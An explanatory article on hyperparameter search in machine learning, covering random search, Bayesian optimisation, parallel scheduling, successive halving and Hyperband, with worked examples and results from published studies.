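# Parallel hyperparameter search, early stopping and small-scale experiments in machine learning research

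## What a hyperparameter search is and what running it in parallel can save

Hyperparameter search, also called hyperparameter optimisation or tuning, means training a machine learning model several times under different settings to find the settings that give the best model. Researchers compare two model designs or two training datasets in much the same way, by training a model with each and keeping the better one. These comparisons require both processors and time. The training runs often do not depend on one another, so a laboratory with enough processors can run many of them at once.

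### Models, runs and hyperparameters

A model is a mathematical function with many adjustable values, called parameters. A language model takes a stretch of text and gives a probability for each piece of text that might come next. *Can LLMs Beat Classical Hyperparameter Optimization Algorithms?* (Ferreira, Wobbe and colleagues, 2026) provides a small example, a language model with about 50 million parameters that learns from web pages. One training run lasts five minutes on a single graphics processor (GPU). At each step, the training program gives the model a batch of text, measures how badly the model predicted it, and shifts every parameter slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error.

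Before any of this can start, someone has to decide how large each shift should be, how many layers the model should have, and a good deal else. These settings are the hyperparameters. They stay outside the training procedure, which learns the parameters from data but takes the hyperparameters as given. The training script in this example has fourteen, of which five give the flavour:

| Hyperparameter | What it sets | Range searched | Starting value |
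|---|---|---|---|
| Depth | Number of layers in the model | 4 to 24 | 8 |
| Learning rate (weight matrices) | Size of each shift in the parameters | 0.005 to 0.2 | 0.04 |
| Batch size | Tokens (words or parts of words) per shift | 65,536 to 2,097,152 | 524,288 |
| Weight decay | How strongly training pulls parameters towards zero | 0 to 0.5 | 0.2 |
| Warm-down ratio | Share of the run over which the learning rate falls | 0.1 to 0.8 | 0.5 |

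A configuration assigns a value to each of the fourteen hyperparameters under search. A run trains one model under one configuration. Researchers compare configurations by validation loss, the trained model's error on data held out from training. For this language model, the loss is measured in bits per byte, roughly the amount of information the model still lacks about each character of unseen text, so lower is better. The starting configuration scores about 0.991, and well-tuned ones score a little under 0.98. Gaps of that size are typical of late-stage tuning and are one reason researchers need many runs to find an improvement.

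It may seem odd that training cannot simply learn the hyperparameters along with everything else. Franceschi, Donini and colleagues (2024), in *Hyperparameter Optimization in Machine Learning*, explain why with a simple text classifier. One of its hyperparameters is the strength of a penalty on large parameters, which keeps the classifier from fitting accidents in the training data. If the training procedure could set that strength itself, it would choose the lowest value on offer whatever the data, because any penalty makes the fit to the training data look worse. The judgement has to come from data that the training procedure has not seen. In symbols, the search looks for the configuration λ that minimises

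*f*(λ) = *M*(*A*(*D*, λ), *V*),

where *A* is the training procedure, *D* the training data, *V* the held-out validation data and *M* the measure of error. (A search that tries enough configurations will begin to fit accidents in *V* too, so an honest estimate of the final model's quality needs a third set of data.)

There is generally no usable formula for *f*, so finding its value at a configuration requires carrying out the run. Trying every combination is impractical even for this toy-sized model, because three values for each of fourteen hyperparameters make about 4.8 million configurations, or some 45 years of five-minute runs on one GPU. A search therefore samples a tiny part of the space, and search methods differ in how they choose configurations and how much compute they give each one.

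### Total compute and elapsed time

A search can be measured by its total compute and its elapsed time. Total compute is the processor time used by all the runs combined, and elapsed time is the time from the start of the search to its result. The two are easy to confuse because they are the same on a single processor.

Suppose a search has 100 runs and each takes one day on one worker. A worker is a processor or group of processors that carries out one run at a time.

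| Workers | Total compute | Elapsed time | Occasions to use new results before choosing more runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 worker-days | 100 days | 99 |
| 10 | 100 worker-days | 10 days | 9 |
| 100 | 100 worker-days | 1 day | 0 |

Going from one worker to a hundred cuts the elapsed time of this search by a factor of a hundred but doesn't change the total compute. This greatly helps a laboratory that is short of time and has idle processors, but not one whose processors are already busy, because the extra workers have to come from another project. A thousand workers would finish the search no sooner than a hundred, since each run still takes a day. To finish in less than a day, the laboratory would have to split each run over more processors or make the runs smaller.

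Runs seldom all take the same time, which reduces the saving from running them in parallel. The online textbook Dive into Deep Learning gives an example in its chapter *Asynchronous Random Search*. The program trains a small neural network to sort pictures of clothing into ten classes, draws the learning rate and batch size at random for each run, and keeps three runs going at a time for 15 minutes. It finished 76 runs, which used about 34 minutes of worker time in total. Perfect use of three workers would have given 45 minutes, and starting up each run presumably took most of the difference. The runs lasted between 17 and 64 seconds. The program used asynchronous scheduling, in which each worker starts a new run as soon as it is free. Under synchronous scheduling, it would have launched three runs at a time and waited for all three to finish before launching more, so two workers would often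 have stood idle while a straggler, a run much slower than the others, finished.

### Searching in sequence and searching side by side

Running configurations in parallel leaves the researcher fewer chances to use earlier results when choosing later configurations, as the last column of the table for the 100-run search shows. With one worker, the researcher can look at each result before choosing the next configuration, but with a hundred workers, all the configurations are fixed before the first result comes in.

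In the clothing classifier search, looking at earlier results might have prevented some failed runs. Of the 76 finished runs, 19 ended with a validation error of 0.9, the error expected from guessing among ten classes. All 19 had a learning rate below 0.04 and a batch size of 77 or more. Six of these failures were among the first twenty runs, enough for a person to spot the pattern, but random search doesn't use earlier results, and thirteen more runs failed the same way. Learning from earlier results makes a good choice more likely but doesn't guarantee one, and random search can also find a good configuration early by luck, as it did here when the sixth run turned out to be the best.

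Bayesian optimisation is the main method for doing this learning automatically. *A Tutorial on Bayesian Optimization* (Frazier, 2018) describes it as best suited to problems with fewer than about twenty dimensions and at most a few hundred runs. The search first tries a few configurations, often random ones, and fits a surrogate model to their results. The surrogate is usually a Gaussian process, a statistical model that gives a predicted loss and a margin of uncertainty for every configuration. The uncertainty is greater for configurations further from those already tried. An acquisition function then combines the prediction and uncertainty into a score for how useful a run would be. The most common one, expected improvement, is E[max(β − *f̂*(λ), 0)], where β is the lowest loss so far and *f̂*(λ) is the surrogate's uncertain estimate of the loss at configuration λ. It is the average amount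 by which a new run would lower β, counting a run that doesn't lower it as zero. A configuration can score well because its predicted loss is low or because its loss is uncertain enough that it could be low. The search runs the configuration with the highest score, refits the surrogate with the new result included, and repeats. Franceschi and colleagues recount that DeepMind used this method to tune its Go-playing program AlphaGo, raising the program's win rate in games against itself from 50% to 66.5%.

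Each choice in this loop depends on earlier results, which is a problem when ten workers become free at once. The ten configurations with the highest scores tend to be nearly identical. In a sequential search, the first result would have removed the uncertainty in that neighbourhood and sent the next run elsewhere, but a batch must be chosen before that result exists. *Information-theoretic Bayesian Optimization* (2025) points out that a second run at the same configuration adds no information if runs are free of noise. Real training has some noise, so a repeat is worth something, though usually less than a run at a new configuration. Google's tuning guide, in its unit *Quasi-random search*, puts the noise at around 0.1 percentage points for one image classifier with an error rate of about 23%.

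A partial remedy is to score a whole batch together, replacing *f̂*(λ) in the formula with the lowest loss that any run in the batch might reach. Near copies then add almost nothing to the score, so the batch spreads out. Finding the best batch under this rule is a harder calculation. A common shortcut is to choose the first configuration, assume that its run returned some fixed value, such as the surrogate's prediction, choose the second on that basis, and repeat until the batch is full. Frazier reports that a more exact procedure has handled batches of up to 128. With any of these methods, the last configuration in the batch is still chosen with no more real results than the first.

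How much the lack of feedback harms a parallel search in practice is less certain. *Dynamic Batch Bayesian Optimization* (2011) cites experiments in which batches generally did worse than one-at-a-time search, especially when the total number of runs was small. It proposes varying the batch size, launching runs together only when the choice of each is nearly independent of how the others turn out. That is a sensible test for any set of experiments, even if no Gaussian process is choosing them. Google's guide offers a rule of thumb from experience that a method that learns from results will rarely beat an evenly spread search that ignores them but has twice the budget, especially when many runs go in parallel. The guide calls this evidence anecdotal and concedes that on some problems the best Bayesian methods win easily. Where the rule holds, a laboratory that needs its answer in a day can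 make up for the lack of feedback by doing twice as many runs. The guide finds Bayesian optimisation much more attractive when only a few runs can go at once and there is time for many in sequence.

### Choosing better and spending less

Bayesian optimisation saves compute by choosing better configurations to try. *Hyperband* (Li, Jamieson and colleagues, 2018) calls this configuration selection and distinguishes it from configuration evaluation, which accepts that many choices will be poor and uses less compute to identify them. In the clothing example, better selection would have avoided most of the 19 failed runs, while more efficient evaluation would have started them and stopped them early. Stopping early can also discard good configurations. One run in that search still had an error of 0.75 after two of its ten passes through the data but finished at a respectable 0.24. Several methods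 combine the two approaches.

Evaluation also takes less compute if the model is smaller. A proxy run is a run on a small model or a small amount of data, made to predict the result of a larger run. A scaling law is a formula, fitted to the results of runs at several sizes, that gives the loss as a function of model size, data or compute. *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026), for instance, fitted scaling laws to models of 4 to 34 million parameters and tested the predictions on models of 268 million, about eight times the largest in the fit. Researchers also fit similar formulas to the best hyperparameters, to predict the best learning rate for a large model before training it.

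A thorough set of small training runs takes a lot of compute, even though each run takes little. *Efficiently Estimating Optimal Hyperparameter Scaling Laws through Power-Law Entropy Search* (Chen, Ament and colleagues, 2026) describes an earlier project that used nearly a million GPU-hours to train more than 3,700 language models and work out how the best learning rate and batch size change with scale. The paper's own method is a form of Bayesian optimisation that chooses each run by how much it should reduce uncertainty about the scaling law per unit of compute. It reached accurate laws with less than a tenth of the compute that a grid search needed. However, it involves more waiting, because it uses the results of earlier runs to choose later ones. A grid search fixes all its runs in advance, so a laboratory with enough processors could start them all at the same time.

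The choice between using more compute and taking more time matters more as AI systems take over parts of the research. In experiments by Ferreira and colleagues, language models proposed configurations for the 50-million-parameter model and in some cases rewrote its training code. Such systems could propose experiments far faster than people do, although the supply of processors would still limit how many they could run. How much of the experimental work in AI research can run in parallel and at small scale, and how much must wait for earlier or larger runs?

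## Random search with independent trials

Random search, the method in the clothing classifier example, is the simplest way to run a hyperparameter search in parallel. Its runs, which papers usually call trials, can all start at once because none of them uses another's result. Grid search, an older method that tries every combination of a few values of each hyperparameter, can also run this way, but random search usually finds a better configuration with the same number of trials.

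### Why random points beat a grid

Suppose a search has nine trials and two hyperparameters, a learning rate that strongly affects the loss and a weight decay that barely does. A three-by-three grid tests only three learning rates, each of them three times. Nine random configurations test nine different learning rates, so one of them is likely to fall closer to the best. Bergstra and Bengio (2012), in *Random Search for Hyper-Parameter Optimization*, use a similar example to explain why grids do badly. They say the loss has a low effective dimension, meaning that a function of fewer variables approximates it well, as when *f*(*x*₁, *x*₂) ≈ *g*(*x*₁). With three irrelevant hyperparameters at three values each, a grid repeats each setting of the relevant ones 27 times, whereas random search covers the relevant ones as densely as if the others weren't there.

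The hyperparameters that matter vary between tasks, which makes it hard to build a grid over only the important ones in advance. Bergstra and Bengio tuned seven hyperparameters of a small neural network on eight image classification tasks, then fitted a Gaussian process to the results to measure how sensitive accuracy was to each hyperparameter. Between one and four mattered, depending on the task. The learning rate mattered on every task, the penalty on large parameters on some, and the size of the network on others. Even a grid with four values for each of four hyperparameters takes 256 trials, and another task may need a grid over different hyperparameters.

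A simulation in the same paper compares the methods without neural networks. It measured how often each method placed a trial inside a target region that filled 1% of a space with three or five dimensions. Some grids did well when the target was a cube. When the target was long in some dimensions and thin in others, as happens when only some hyperparameters matter, every grid did worse than random search, because a long, thin target tends to contain either several grid points in a row or none. Quasi-random sequences, which spread points more evenly than chance does, found the target a few percentage points more often than random search.

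### The chance of finding a good configuration

Suppose that a fraction *q* of the search space counts as good. One random trial misses the good part with probability 1 − *q*, and *n* independent trials all miss it with probability (1 − *q*)^*n*. The chance that at least one trial lands there is therefore

1 − (1 − *q*)^*n*.

With 59 independent random trials, the probability that at least one lands in the best 5% of the search space is 1 − 0.95^59, or just over 95%. Reaching the same probability takes 299 trials for the best 1% and about 3,000 for the best 0.1%.

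The number of hyperparameters doesn't appear in the formula, so 59 trials are enough whether the search has three hyperparameters or thirty. However, the guarantee covers only a configuration's rank within the search space, not how far its loss is from the best. If only 2% of the configurations train properly, most of the top 5% are failures. Adding hyperparameters or widening their ranges can easily make good configurations rarer, so a configuration in the top 5% is less likely to be good.

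### Random search against grids and experts

Bergstra and Bengio tested random search by repeating an earlier study, in which Larochelle and colleagues (2007) had tuned neural networks with grids that averaged 100 trials per task. The eight tasks included recognising handwritten digits, some of them rotated or placed over photographs, and telling tall rectangles from wide ones. For each task, Bergstra and Bengio ran 256 random trials, then split them into smaller groups to see how good the best of 2, 4 or 8 trials would typically be. Eight random trials over the same seven hyperparameters as the grids were enough to match or beat the grid.

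The rest of the 256 trials also varied how the program prepared the images before training, which brought the number of hyperparameters to nine. Random search now needed 32 trials to beat the old grids consistently, because many ways of preparing the images made the results worse. But with 64 or more trials, it found better models than the smaller space had produced. A grid covering just four settings of one of the new options would have taken about 500 trials per task.

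The tasks also differed in difficulty as effective dimension would predict. Results levelled off quickly, often after about two trials, when only one or two hyperparameters mattered, but the search needed at least eight trials when three or four did. This is a correlation across eight tasks, several of them variants of the same digit images, but it fits the explanation.

Random search did less well on deep belief networks, which first learn one layer at a time from unlabelled data and then train as a whole on labelled data. With three layers, they had 32 hyperparameters, and a grid with two values of each would take more than four billion trials. Larochelle and colleagues had instead tuned them by hand, using small grids and choosing each step based on earlier results. With 128 trials per task, random search found a better model than the experts on one task, an equally good one on four and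 a worse one on three. (The paper's abstract gives the number of tasks as seven, but its results cover eight.) The experts had used an average of 41 trials and could apply what they learned on one task to the next. Random search came close to their results without their judgement, but it took about three times as many trials.

A companion paper had already called random search unreliable for these networks. *Algorithms for Hyper-Parameter Optimization* (Bergstra, Bardenet and colleagues, 2011) compared random search with two methods that learn from earlier trials, using the two tasks that looked hardest for random search. One method was Bayesian optimisation with a Gaussian process. The other, the tree-structured Parzen estimator (TPE), sorts past configurations into a better group and a worse group, then proposes new ones that resemble the better group more than the worse one. Each automatic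 method had up to 200 trials, while the experts had used 82 on the first task and 27 on the second.

| Search method | Error, recognising convex shapes | Error, rotated digits over photographs |
|---|---|---|
| TPE | 14.1% | 44.6% |
| Gaussian process | 16.7% | 47.1% |
| Experts with small grids | 18.6% | 47.4% |
| Random search | 19.0% | 50.5% |

Part of TPE's lead may come from being allowed to try values outside the ranges set for random search. The Gaussian process had to stay inside those ranges and still did better than random search on both tasks, so learning from results seems to have helped, at least on these two tasks. But each adaptive search ran up to five trials at a time and took about 24 hours. No trial could last more than an hour, so a laboratory with 200 GPUs could have finished the random search within an hour, although with a worse model.

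### How fast the returns diminish

The formula for the chance of a hit shows how the rank of the best trial improves as a search grows. Predicting how that trial's loss improves also requires knowing the shape of the loss near the best configuration. In *Hyperparameter Loss Surfaces Are Simple Near their Optima*, Lourie, He and Cho (2025) propose a "noisy quadratic" model, in which the loss in this region is approximately quadratic, plus random noise from training.

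If we ignore the noise, the slope is zero at the lowest point of a smooth loss surface, so a small step away raises the loss in proportion to the square of the step. Steps in some directions hardly raise it. The effective number of hyperparameters, γ, is the number of directions that raise the loss noticeably. It can be lower than the number of hyperparameters searched because some have little effect, or because a change in one can make up for a change in another.

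Let the gap *g* be the difference between a configuration's loss and the lowest loss possible. Configurations with a gap of at most *g* lie within a distance proportional to √*g* of the optimum in each of the γ directions. Together they fill an ellipsoid whose volume is proportional to (√*g*)^γ, which is *g*^(γ/2). If random search samples the space evenly, a trial lands in this ellipsoid with probability

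P(gap ≤ *g*) = (*g*/*w*)^(γ/2),

where *w* is the largest gap in the space. The best of *M* trials typically ranks in about the top 1/*M*. Setting the probability equal to 1/*M* and solving for *g* gives

*g* ≈ *w* × *M*^(−2/γ).

Halving the gap therefore takes 2^(γ/2) times as many trials. *Small-Scale Experiments* derives a more exact formula for the average gap, which includes a constant that depends on γ. For γ = 2, the average is *w*/(*M* + 1). The table below uses that derivation to show the average gap as a share of *w* for four values of γ.

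| γ | Gap after 10 trials | Gap after 100 trials | Gap after 1,000 trials | Trials needed to halve the gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5% | 0.02% | 0.0002% | 1.4 times as many |
| 2 | 9% | 1% | 0.1% | 2 times as many |
| 4 | 27% | 9% | 3% | 4 times as many |
| 10 | 57% | 37% | 23% | 32 times as many |

A thousand trials with ten effective hyperparameters (γ = 10) leave a larger gap to the optimum than ten trials with two (γ = 2). Even one extra effective hyperparameter greatly increases the number of trials needed. *Small-Scale Experiments* calculates that, if the searches are otherwise alike, 100 trials at γ = 2 get as close to the optimum as about 14 trials at γ = 1 or 858 at γ = 3.

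The formula also quantifies the difference between rank and loss. A configuration at the edge of the top 5% has a gap of 5% of *w* when γ = 2, but 55% when γ = 10. In the second case, the best of 59 trials is almost certain to be in the top 5% but may still miss more than half of the possible improvement.

### Whether real searches follow the rule

Lourie and colleagues checked the model by training 1,024 random configurations each of a language model with 33 million parameters, the image classifier ResNet18, and a text model that predicts whether one sentence follows from another. The predicted distribution of losses closely matched the best 44%, 34% and 57% of configurations respectively. The best of even two or three random trials usually falls within these shares, so the prediction applies to nearly the whole search. The fit involves some judgement, because the researchers chose by eye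 where the quadratic region begins.

They report low values of γ. It was about 2 for each of three image classifiers of different designs, in searches over seven hyperparameters, and about 1 for two text models with five hyperparameters. It also tends to fall as models grow. These values correspond to the top two rows of the table, where random search improves quickly, while the rows for 4 and 10 illustrate harder cases. A high γ would help to explain the trouble with deep belief networks, but neither of the papers on them estimated it.

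The *M*^(−2/γ) rule assumes no noise, which limits how far it can apply. When Lourie and colleagues retrained the same ResNet18 configurations 128 times each, the error rates of the good ones varied between runs with a standard deviation of about 0.12 percentage points. Once the gap is smaller than that, a further trial may have a lower error because of a lucky random seed, the number that fixes the model's starting parameters and the order of its data. The lowest error in a long search can even be below the best configuration's average error. A laboratory that has reached this point would do better to retrain its leading configurations several times than to keep drawing new ones.

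The results of shorter searches depend more on which configurations they happen to draw. Google tuned a larger image classifier, ResNet-50, with 100 quasi-random trials and used the results to simulate smaller searches. Searches with 6 trials varied much more in quality than searches with 20. Even with 20 trials, the difference between a lucky search and an unlucky one was probably larger than the usual variation between random seeds.

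A laboratory can use the noisy quadratic model to judge whether more trials are worth running. Lourie and colleagues fitted it to just 48 trials in each setting and projected, with a margin of error, how the search would keep improving beyond them. An earlier method that made no assumption about the shape of the loss gave no useful bounds after eight trials.

### What additional workers buy

Independent trials are easy to run on a large cluster. Bergstra and Bengio point out that a researcher can stop a random search at any time, add computers halfway through, or drop a trial whose computer has failed, and still have a valid random search. A grid with missing points leaves gaps in its coverage, and an adaptive search needs a central program to track which trials have finished before choosing the next. Google's guide adds that the results of a non-adaptive search are statistically the same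 whether its trials run in parallel or in sequence. The researcher can also change the measure of success afterwards without repeating any trials, because no choice of configuration depended on the old measure. This simplicity is one reason random search serves as a baseline for newer methods, including AI agents that run their own tuning experiments.

A search of fixed size speeds up almost in proportion to the number of workers until every trial has its own worker. Workers beyond that number can only run additional trials, whose value depends on γ. Doubling both workers and trials leaves the finishing time unchanged and, by the *M*^(−2/γ) rule, cuts the remaining gap by half if γ = 2, by 29% if γ = 4 and by 13% if γ = 10. Halving the gap in the same time with γ = 10 would take 32 times as many workers and 32 times as much compute.

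## Stopping weak runs early with successive halving and Hyperband

Random search trains every configuration to the end, including those that are clearly failing after a few minutes. Successive halving starts many runs, compares them early in training and continues only the best, so the same compute covers many more configurations. This works if a run's early rank is a good guide to its final rank. Hyperband repeats successive halving with different starting lengths, because researchers seldom know in advance how early they can judge a run.

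### Successive halving step by step

Successive halving comes from research on bandit problems, in which a gambler must find the best of several slot machines with a limited number of pulls. Jamieson and Talwalkar (2015), in *Non-stochastic Best Arm Identification and Hyperparameter Optimization*, applied it to hyperparameter search. Each configuration corresponds to a machine, and each pull trains it a little further. The search has four steps:

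1. Draw *n* configurations at random and give each run a small amount of resource, such as one epoch (one pass through the training data).
2. Measure the validation loss of every run.
3. Keep the best 1/η of the runs and stop the rest.
4. Train the survivors until each has had η times as much resource as before, then return to step 2. The search ends when the last survivors reach the maximum, R.

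The number η is the reduction factor, and each level of resource is a rung. The 2015 version used η = 2, which gives the method its name. Li and colleagues, who developed Hyperband, suggest 3 or 4 and report that the results are not very sensitive to the choice. With R = 81 epochs and η = 3, one bracket, meaning one complete pass of successive halving, looks like this:

| Rung | Runs | Epochs each run has had | Cost if runs restart | Cost if runs resume |
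|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 81 | 1 | 81 | 81 |
| 2 | 27 | 3 | 81 | 54 |
| 3 | 9 | 9 | 81 | 54 |
| 4 | 3 | 27 | 81 | 54 |
| 5 | 1 | 81 | 81 | 54 |
| Total | | | 405 epochs | 297 epochs |

Training all 81 configurations in full would take 6,561 epochs, 16 times as much compute as the restarting version and 22 times as much as the resuming one. To resume a run, the program has to save the model's parameters, the optimiser's internal state and the position in the learning-rate schedule. *Faynt* (2026), a project that trained models to play the fighting game Super Smash Bros. Melee, did this with η = 2, starting from eight configurations for a model with 10 million parameters and sixteen for one with 75 million.

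The saving in elapsed time depends on the number of workers. If every epoch takes equally long and runs resume, the example bracket finishes after the following number of epochs:

| Workers | All 81 runs in full | Successive halving |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6,561 | 297 |
| 9 | 729 | 93 |
| 81 | 81 | 81 |

With one worker per run, early stopping saves no time, because the winning run still has to train for 81 epochs. It does free most of the workers early, 54 of them after the first epoch. With nine workers, the search is nearly eight times faster, although eight of them are idle while the last run finishes. An asynchronous version of the method uses these idle workers.

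### Many short runs or a few long ones

With 405 epochs available, a researcher could train five runs in full, or start 81 runs and judge them after one epoch. Starting 81 runs makes it more likely that at least one has a good configuration, but judging them so early makes it more likely that the researcher will discard a good one. Li and colleagues explain which option is better using an envelope around each learning curve, which plots a run's loss against the resource it has used.

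Suppose two configurations have final losses ν₁ and ν₂, with ν₁ the lower. Let *e*(*t*) be the furthest that either run's loss can be from its final value after *t* epochs. The better run's loss is then at most ν₁ + *e*(*t*), and the worse run's is at least ν₂ − *e*(*t*). Once

*e*(*t*) < (ν₂ − ν₁)/2,

the better run must be below the midpoint between the two final losses and the worse run above it, so their current order is their final order. With final losses of 0.20 and 0.30, this happens once both runs are within 0.05 of their final values. If the envelope shrinks as 1/*t*, that takes just over 20 epochs. With final losses of 0.20 and 0.21 it takes just over 200. Before then the order may be right or wrong.

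Near ties therefore take the longest to settle. In *Faynt*, the two finalists among the smaller models stayed within 0.0005 of each other through 8 billion training targets. The researchers kept both because the result was so close, and only later found that one was less stable.

Most random configurations are much worse than the best one, so a search can reject them after little training. A search that trains all its runs equally has to give every run as much resource as the hardest comparison needs, whereas successive halving needs roughly the sum of what each comparison needs, times a logarithmic factor. Li and colleagues work this out for an envelope that shrinks as *t*^(−1/α) and a search space in which the chance of drawing a configuration within *g* of the best is proportional to *g*^β. Getting within *g* of the best then takes compute proportional to

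(1/*g*)^(α+β) with equal training, and (1/*g*)^max(α,β) with successive halving,

ignoring logarithms. In the noisy quadratic model of random search, β is half the effective number of hyperparameters. With two effective hyperparameters and α = 1, halving the remaining gap takes four times the compute under equal training and about twice the compute under successive halving. The advantage is smaller if runs converge slowly and have a maximum length. In the extreme case, successive halving needs about as much compute as training everything in full.

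The best number of runs to start depends on α and β, which the researcher usually doesn't know.

### How Hyperband hedges

Hyperband tries several starting numbers of runs. For R = 81 and η = 3, it runs five brackets, which differ in how long each run trains before the first comparison. The table shows how many runs reach each rung.

| Epochs per run | First comparison at 1 epoch | At 3 | At 9 | At 27 | At 81 |
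|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 81 | | | | |
| 3 | 27 | 27 | | | |
| 9 | 9 | 9 | 9 | | |
| 27 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 6 | |
| 81 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 5 |
| Cost if runs restart | 405 | 324 | 243 | 324 | 405 |

The last bracket is a random search with five runs, none of which is stopped early. These numbers come from Li and colleagues' example, but their pseudocode starts somewhat more runs in the three middle brackets (34, 15 and 8), which brings the total training in each closer to 405 epochs.

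All five brackets together take 1,701 epochs, the equivalent of 21 full runs, and try 128 configurations. A researcher who knew that one epoch was enough to judge a run could use the same compute to repeat the first bracket four times and try 324. Hedging across all five brackets need not take longer than running one, however, because the brackets don't depend on one another. With 128 workers and resumed runs, all five would finish in the time one run takes to train for 81 epochs.

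Li and colleagues prove that Hyperband needs only logarithmic factors more budget than successive halving with the best starting number of configurations. Their main proof is for a version with no fixed R. For a total budget *B*, this version tries starting numbers of 2, 4, 8 and so on. One of these roughly log *B* numbers is close to the best choice, so trying them all multiplies the budget needed by at most about log *B*. The search then doubles *B* and repeats. Each budget is larger than all the earlier ones combined, so not knowing the right budget in advance adds only a small further factor. The proof assumes that configurations are independent random draws and that each run's loss settles towards a final value, but it doesn't assume a particular shape of learning curve.

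In practice the logarithmic factor is roughly the number of brackets, and a factor of four or five matters to a laboratory short of compute. Li and colleagues tested whether the extra compute was worthwhile by tuning a small network that recognises handwritten digits. They used the brackets in the table and averaged over 70 searches. The bracket that first compared runs at three epochs did best. Hyperband, which doesn't require choosing a bracket in advance, came close to it and did better than random search.

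### The 2018 experiments

The main tests tuned eight hyperparameters of an image classifier on three datasets: CIFAR-10 (small photographs of animals and vehicles), the rotated digits on photographic backgrounds that had proved difficult for random search in 2011, and SVHN (house numbers from street photographs). Every method had a budget of 50R, enough to train 50 configurations in full, and the researchers repeated each search ten times. Hyperband used η = 4 and completed its five brackets twice.

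Hyperband needed less than a twentieth of the compute that random search did to reach the same error. Its first results, after a budget of 5R, were often as good as what other methods found after 50R. On CIFAR-10 it was more than ten times faster than every competitor, including three Bayesian methods.

The exception was SVHN, where Hyperband found a good configuration sooner, but the Bayesian methods were competitive and one did better. That method combined SMAC, which uses a random forest as its surrogate model, with a rule that extrapolates learning curves to stop poor runs. Its success suggests that it is worth combining better choices of configuration with early stopping. Across the three datasets, only Hyperband and this version of SMAC consistently beat a random search with twice the budget.

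Hyperband's most aggressive bracket, repeated on its own, did better than the full method on all three datasets. Li and colleagues concede that in hindsight they should have run only that bracket. They consider aggressive stopping generally safe for neural networks, but they could not have known beforehand that it would suit these tasks.

The speedup varied widely in other experiments. Hyperband tuned a kernel classifier 70 times faster than random search when the resource was the size of the training subset, partly because training time grew with the square of that size. The first bracket tried more than 250 configurations in about 20 minutes, while the competing methods tried three. On a related problem with only three hyperparameters, Hyperband was about six times faster than random search. Random search already covers a small space fairly well, so trying more configurations helps less.

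Hyperband's gains were weakest on a collection of 117 mostly small datasets, where each search had one hour to choose among 15 types of classifier and set up to 110 hyperparameters. Hyperband ranked ahead of random search on test error but behind the Bayesian methods, and random search with twice the budget beat them all. Nearly all the methods' error rates were within half a percentage point of random search's. Many of the small datasets took only seconds to train on, so starting a run took as much time as stopping it early could save. On the larger ones, only a handful of runs fitted into the hour. Hyperband ranked first on the 21 datasets where using less data made training substantially faster, narrowly ahead of random search with twice the budget.

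### When the slow starter would have won

Successive halving can discard the best configuration when learning curves cross. Bergsma, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling with Collapse*, give a simple model of how this happens. With a constant learning rate, the loss above its minimum after a fraction *t* of the run is

*L*(*t*) = (*A*/τ)(1 − e^(−2*t*/τ)) + *B*e^(−2*t*/τ).

The first term is noise from training on small batches, which builds up to *A*/τ and sets a floor on the loss. The second is the error left over from the random starting point, which fades as training goes on. The timescale τ is roughly the share of the run over which the optimiser averages its updates, and it equals 1 divided by the product of the learning rate, the weight decay and the number of steps. A lower learning rate makes τ longer, so the loss falls more slowly but to a lower floor.

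This example uses *A* = 0.02 and *B* = 1, and compares a high learning rate (τ = 0.1) with one a quarter as large (τ = 0.4) at the rungs of the 81-epoch bracket.

| Epoch | Loss, high learning rate | Loss, low learning rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.82 | 0.94 |
| 3 | 0.58 | 0.84 |
| 9 | 0.29 | 0.60 |
| 27 | 0.20 | 0.23 |
| 81 | 0.20 | 0.06 |

The run with the low learning rate finishes far ahead of the high-rate run but trails it at every rung where successive halving stops runs. If a third of the 81 runs behave like the high-rate run, the search discards every low-rate run after one epoch. The curves cross at about epoch 30, just after the last comparison. Four of Hyperband's five brackets compare runs at or before epoch 27. Only the fifth, which trains five configurations in full, is sure to keep a low-rate configuration if it samples one.

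This doesn't contradict the envelope argument. At epoch 27 the low-rate run is still 0.17 above its final loss, while half the final gap between the two runs is only 0.07, so the argument doesn't guarantee their order at that point. Hyperband's guarantee likewise uses an envelope wide enough for the slowest run in the search space, so a few runs that start slowly can greatly increase the budget it requires.

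Learning-rate decay can push the error in the opposite direction. Most training runs lower the learning rate towards the end. Wu, Ren and colleagues (2018), in *Understanding Short-Horizon Bias in Stochastic Meta-Optimization*, explain the effect with a loss surface that is steep in some directions and shallow in others. A high learning rate makes the parameters bounce in the steep directions, which temporarily raises the loss, but it also makes faster progress along the shallow ones. When the learning rate falls, the bouncing dies down and the progress remains. Comparing runs before the decay therefore favours learning rates that are too low.

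Wu and colleagues calculated this for a surface with 1,000 dimensions. Low learning rates gave a lower loss after a fixed number of steps, but higher ones did better after 50 more steps with a decaying rate. In experiments on neural networks, automatic tuning based on only the next 100 steps produced learning rates that were too small by several orders of magnitude. Most successive halving searches compare runs over many more steps than that, so their bias is probably smaller.

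A search could avoid comparing runs before their learning rates decay by restarting them at each rung with a complete schedule that ends at that rung. This takes more training (405 epochs against 297 in the example) and introduces a different bias. The best peak learning rate often falls as training gets longer, according to earlier work discussed in *Balancing Early Performance Sacrifices with Long-Term Gains* (Topollai and Choromanska, 2026), so short complete runs may favour rates that are too high for the long one.

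Topollai and Choromanska studied warm-up, the period at the start of training when the learning rate rises to its peak. In some pairs of stable language-model runs, they found that the run with the longer warm-up started worse but finished better. In their best runs, warm-up took between 23% and 39% of training. Successive halving would evaluate such a run several times before its learning rate peaked. Decay was less of a problem here because adding it to the end of these runs mostly left the ranking of warm-up lengths unchanged.

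### How well early ranks have held up

On standard tuning benchmarks, configurations' early ranks are a reliable guide to their final ranks. *Is One Epoch All You Need For Multi-Fidelity Hyperparameter Optimization?* (Egelé, Guyon and colleagues, 2023) tested a simpler rule than successive halving. The rule was to train 200 random configurations for one epoch each, keep the best three and train those for 100 epochs. This took 500 epochs, against 20,000 for training all 200 in full, and the final error was similar. Successive halving also reached a similar error but used about four times as many epochs as the simpler rule.

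To find out why, Egelé and colleagues plotted the ranks of 1,000 configurations throughout training. Good and bad configurations had separated after one epoch, and the order among the good ones settled after about five. Most of these benchmarks consist of small networks trained on tabular data, and they take the result as a reason to build harder benchmarks.

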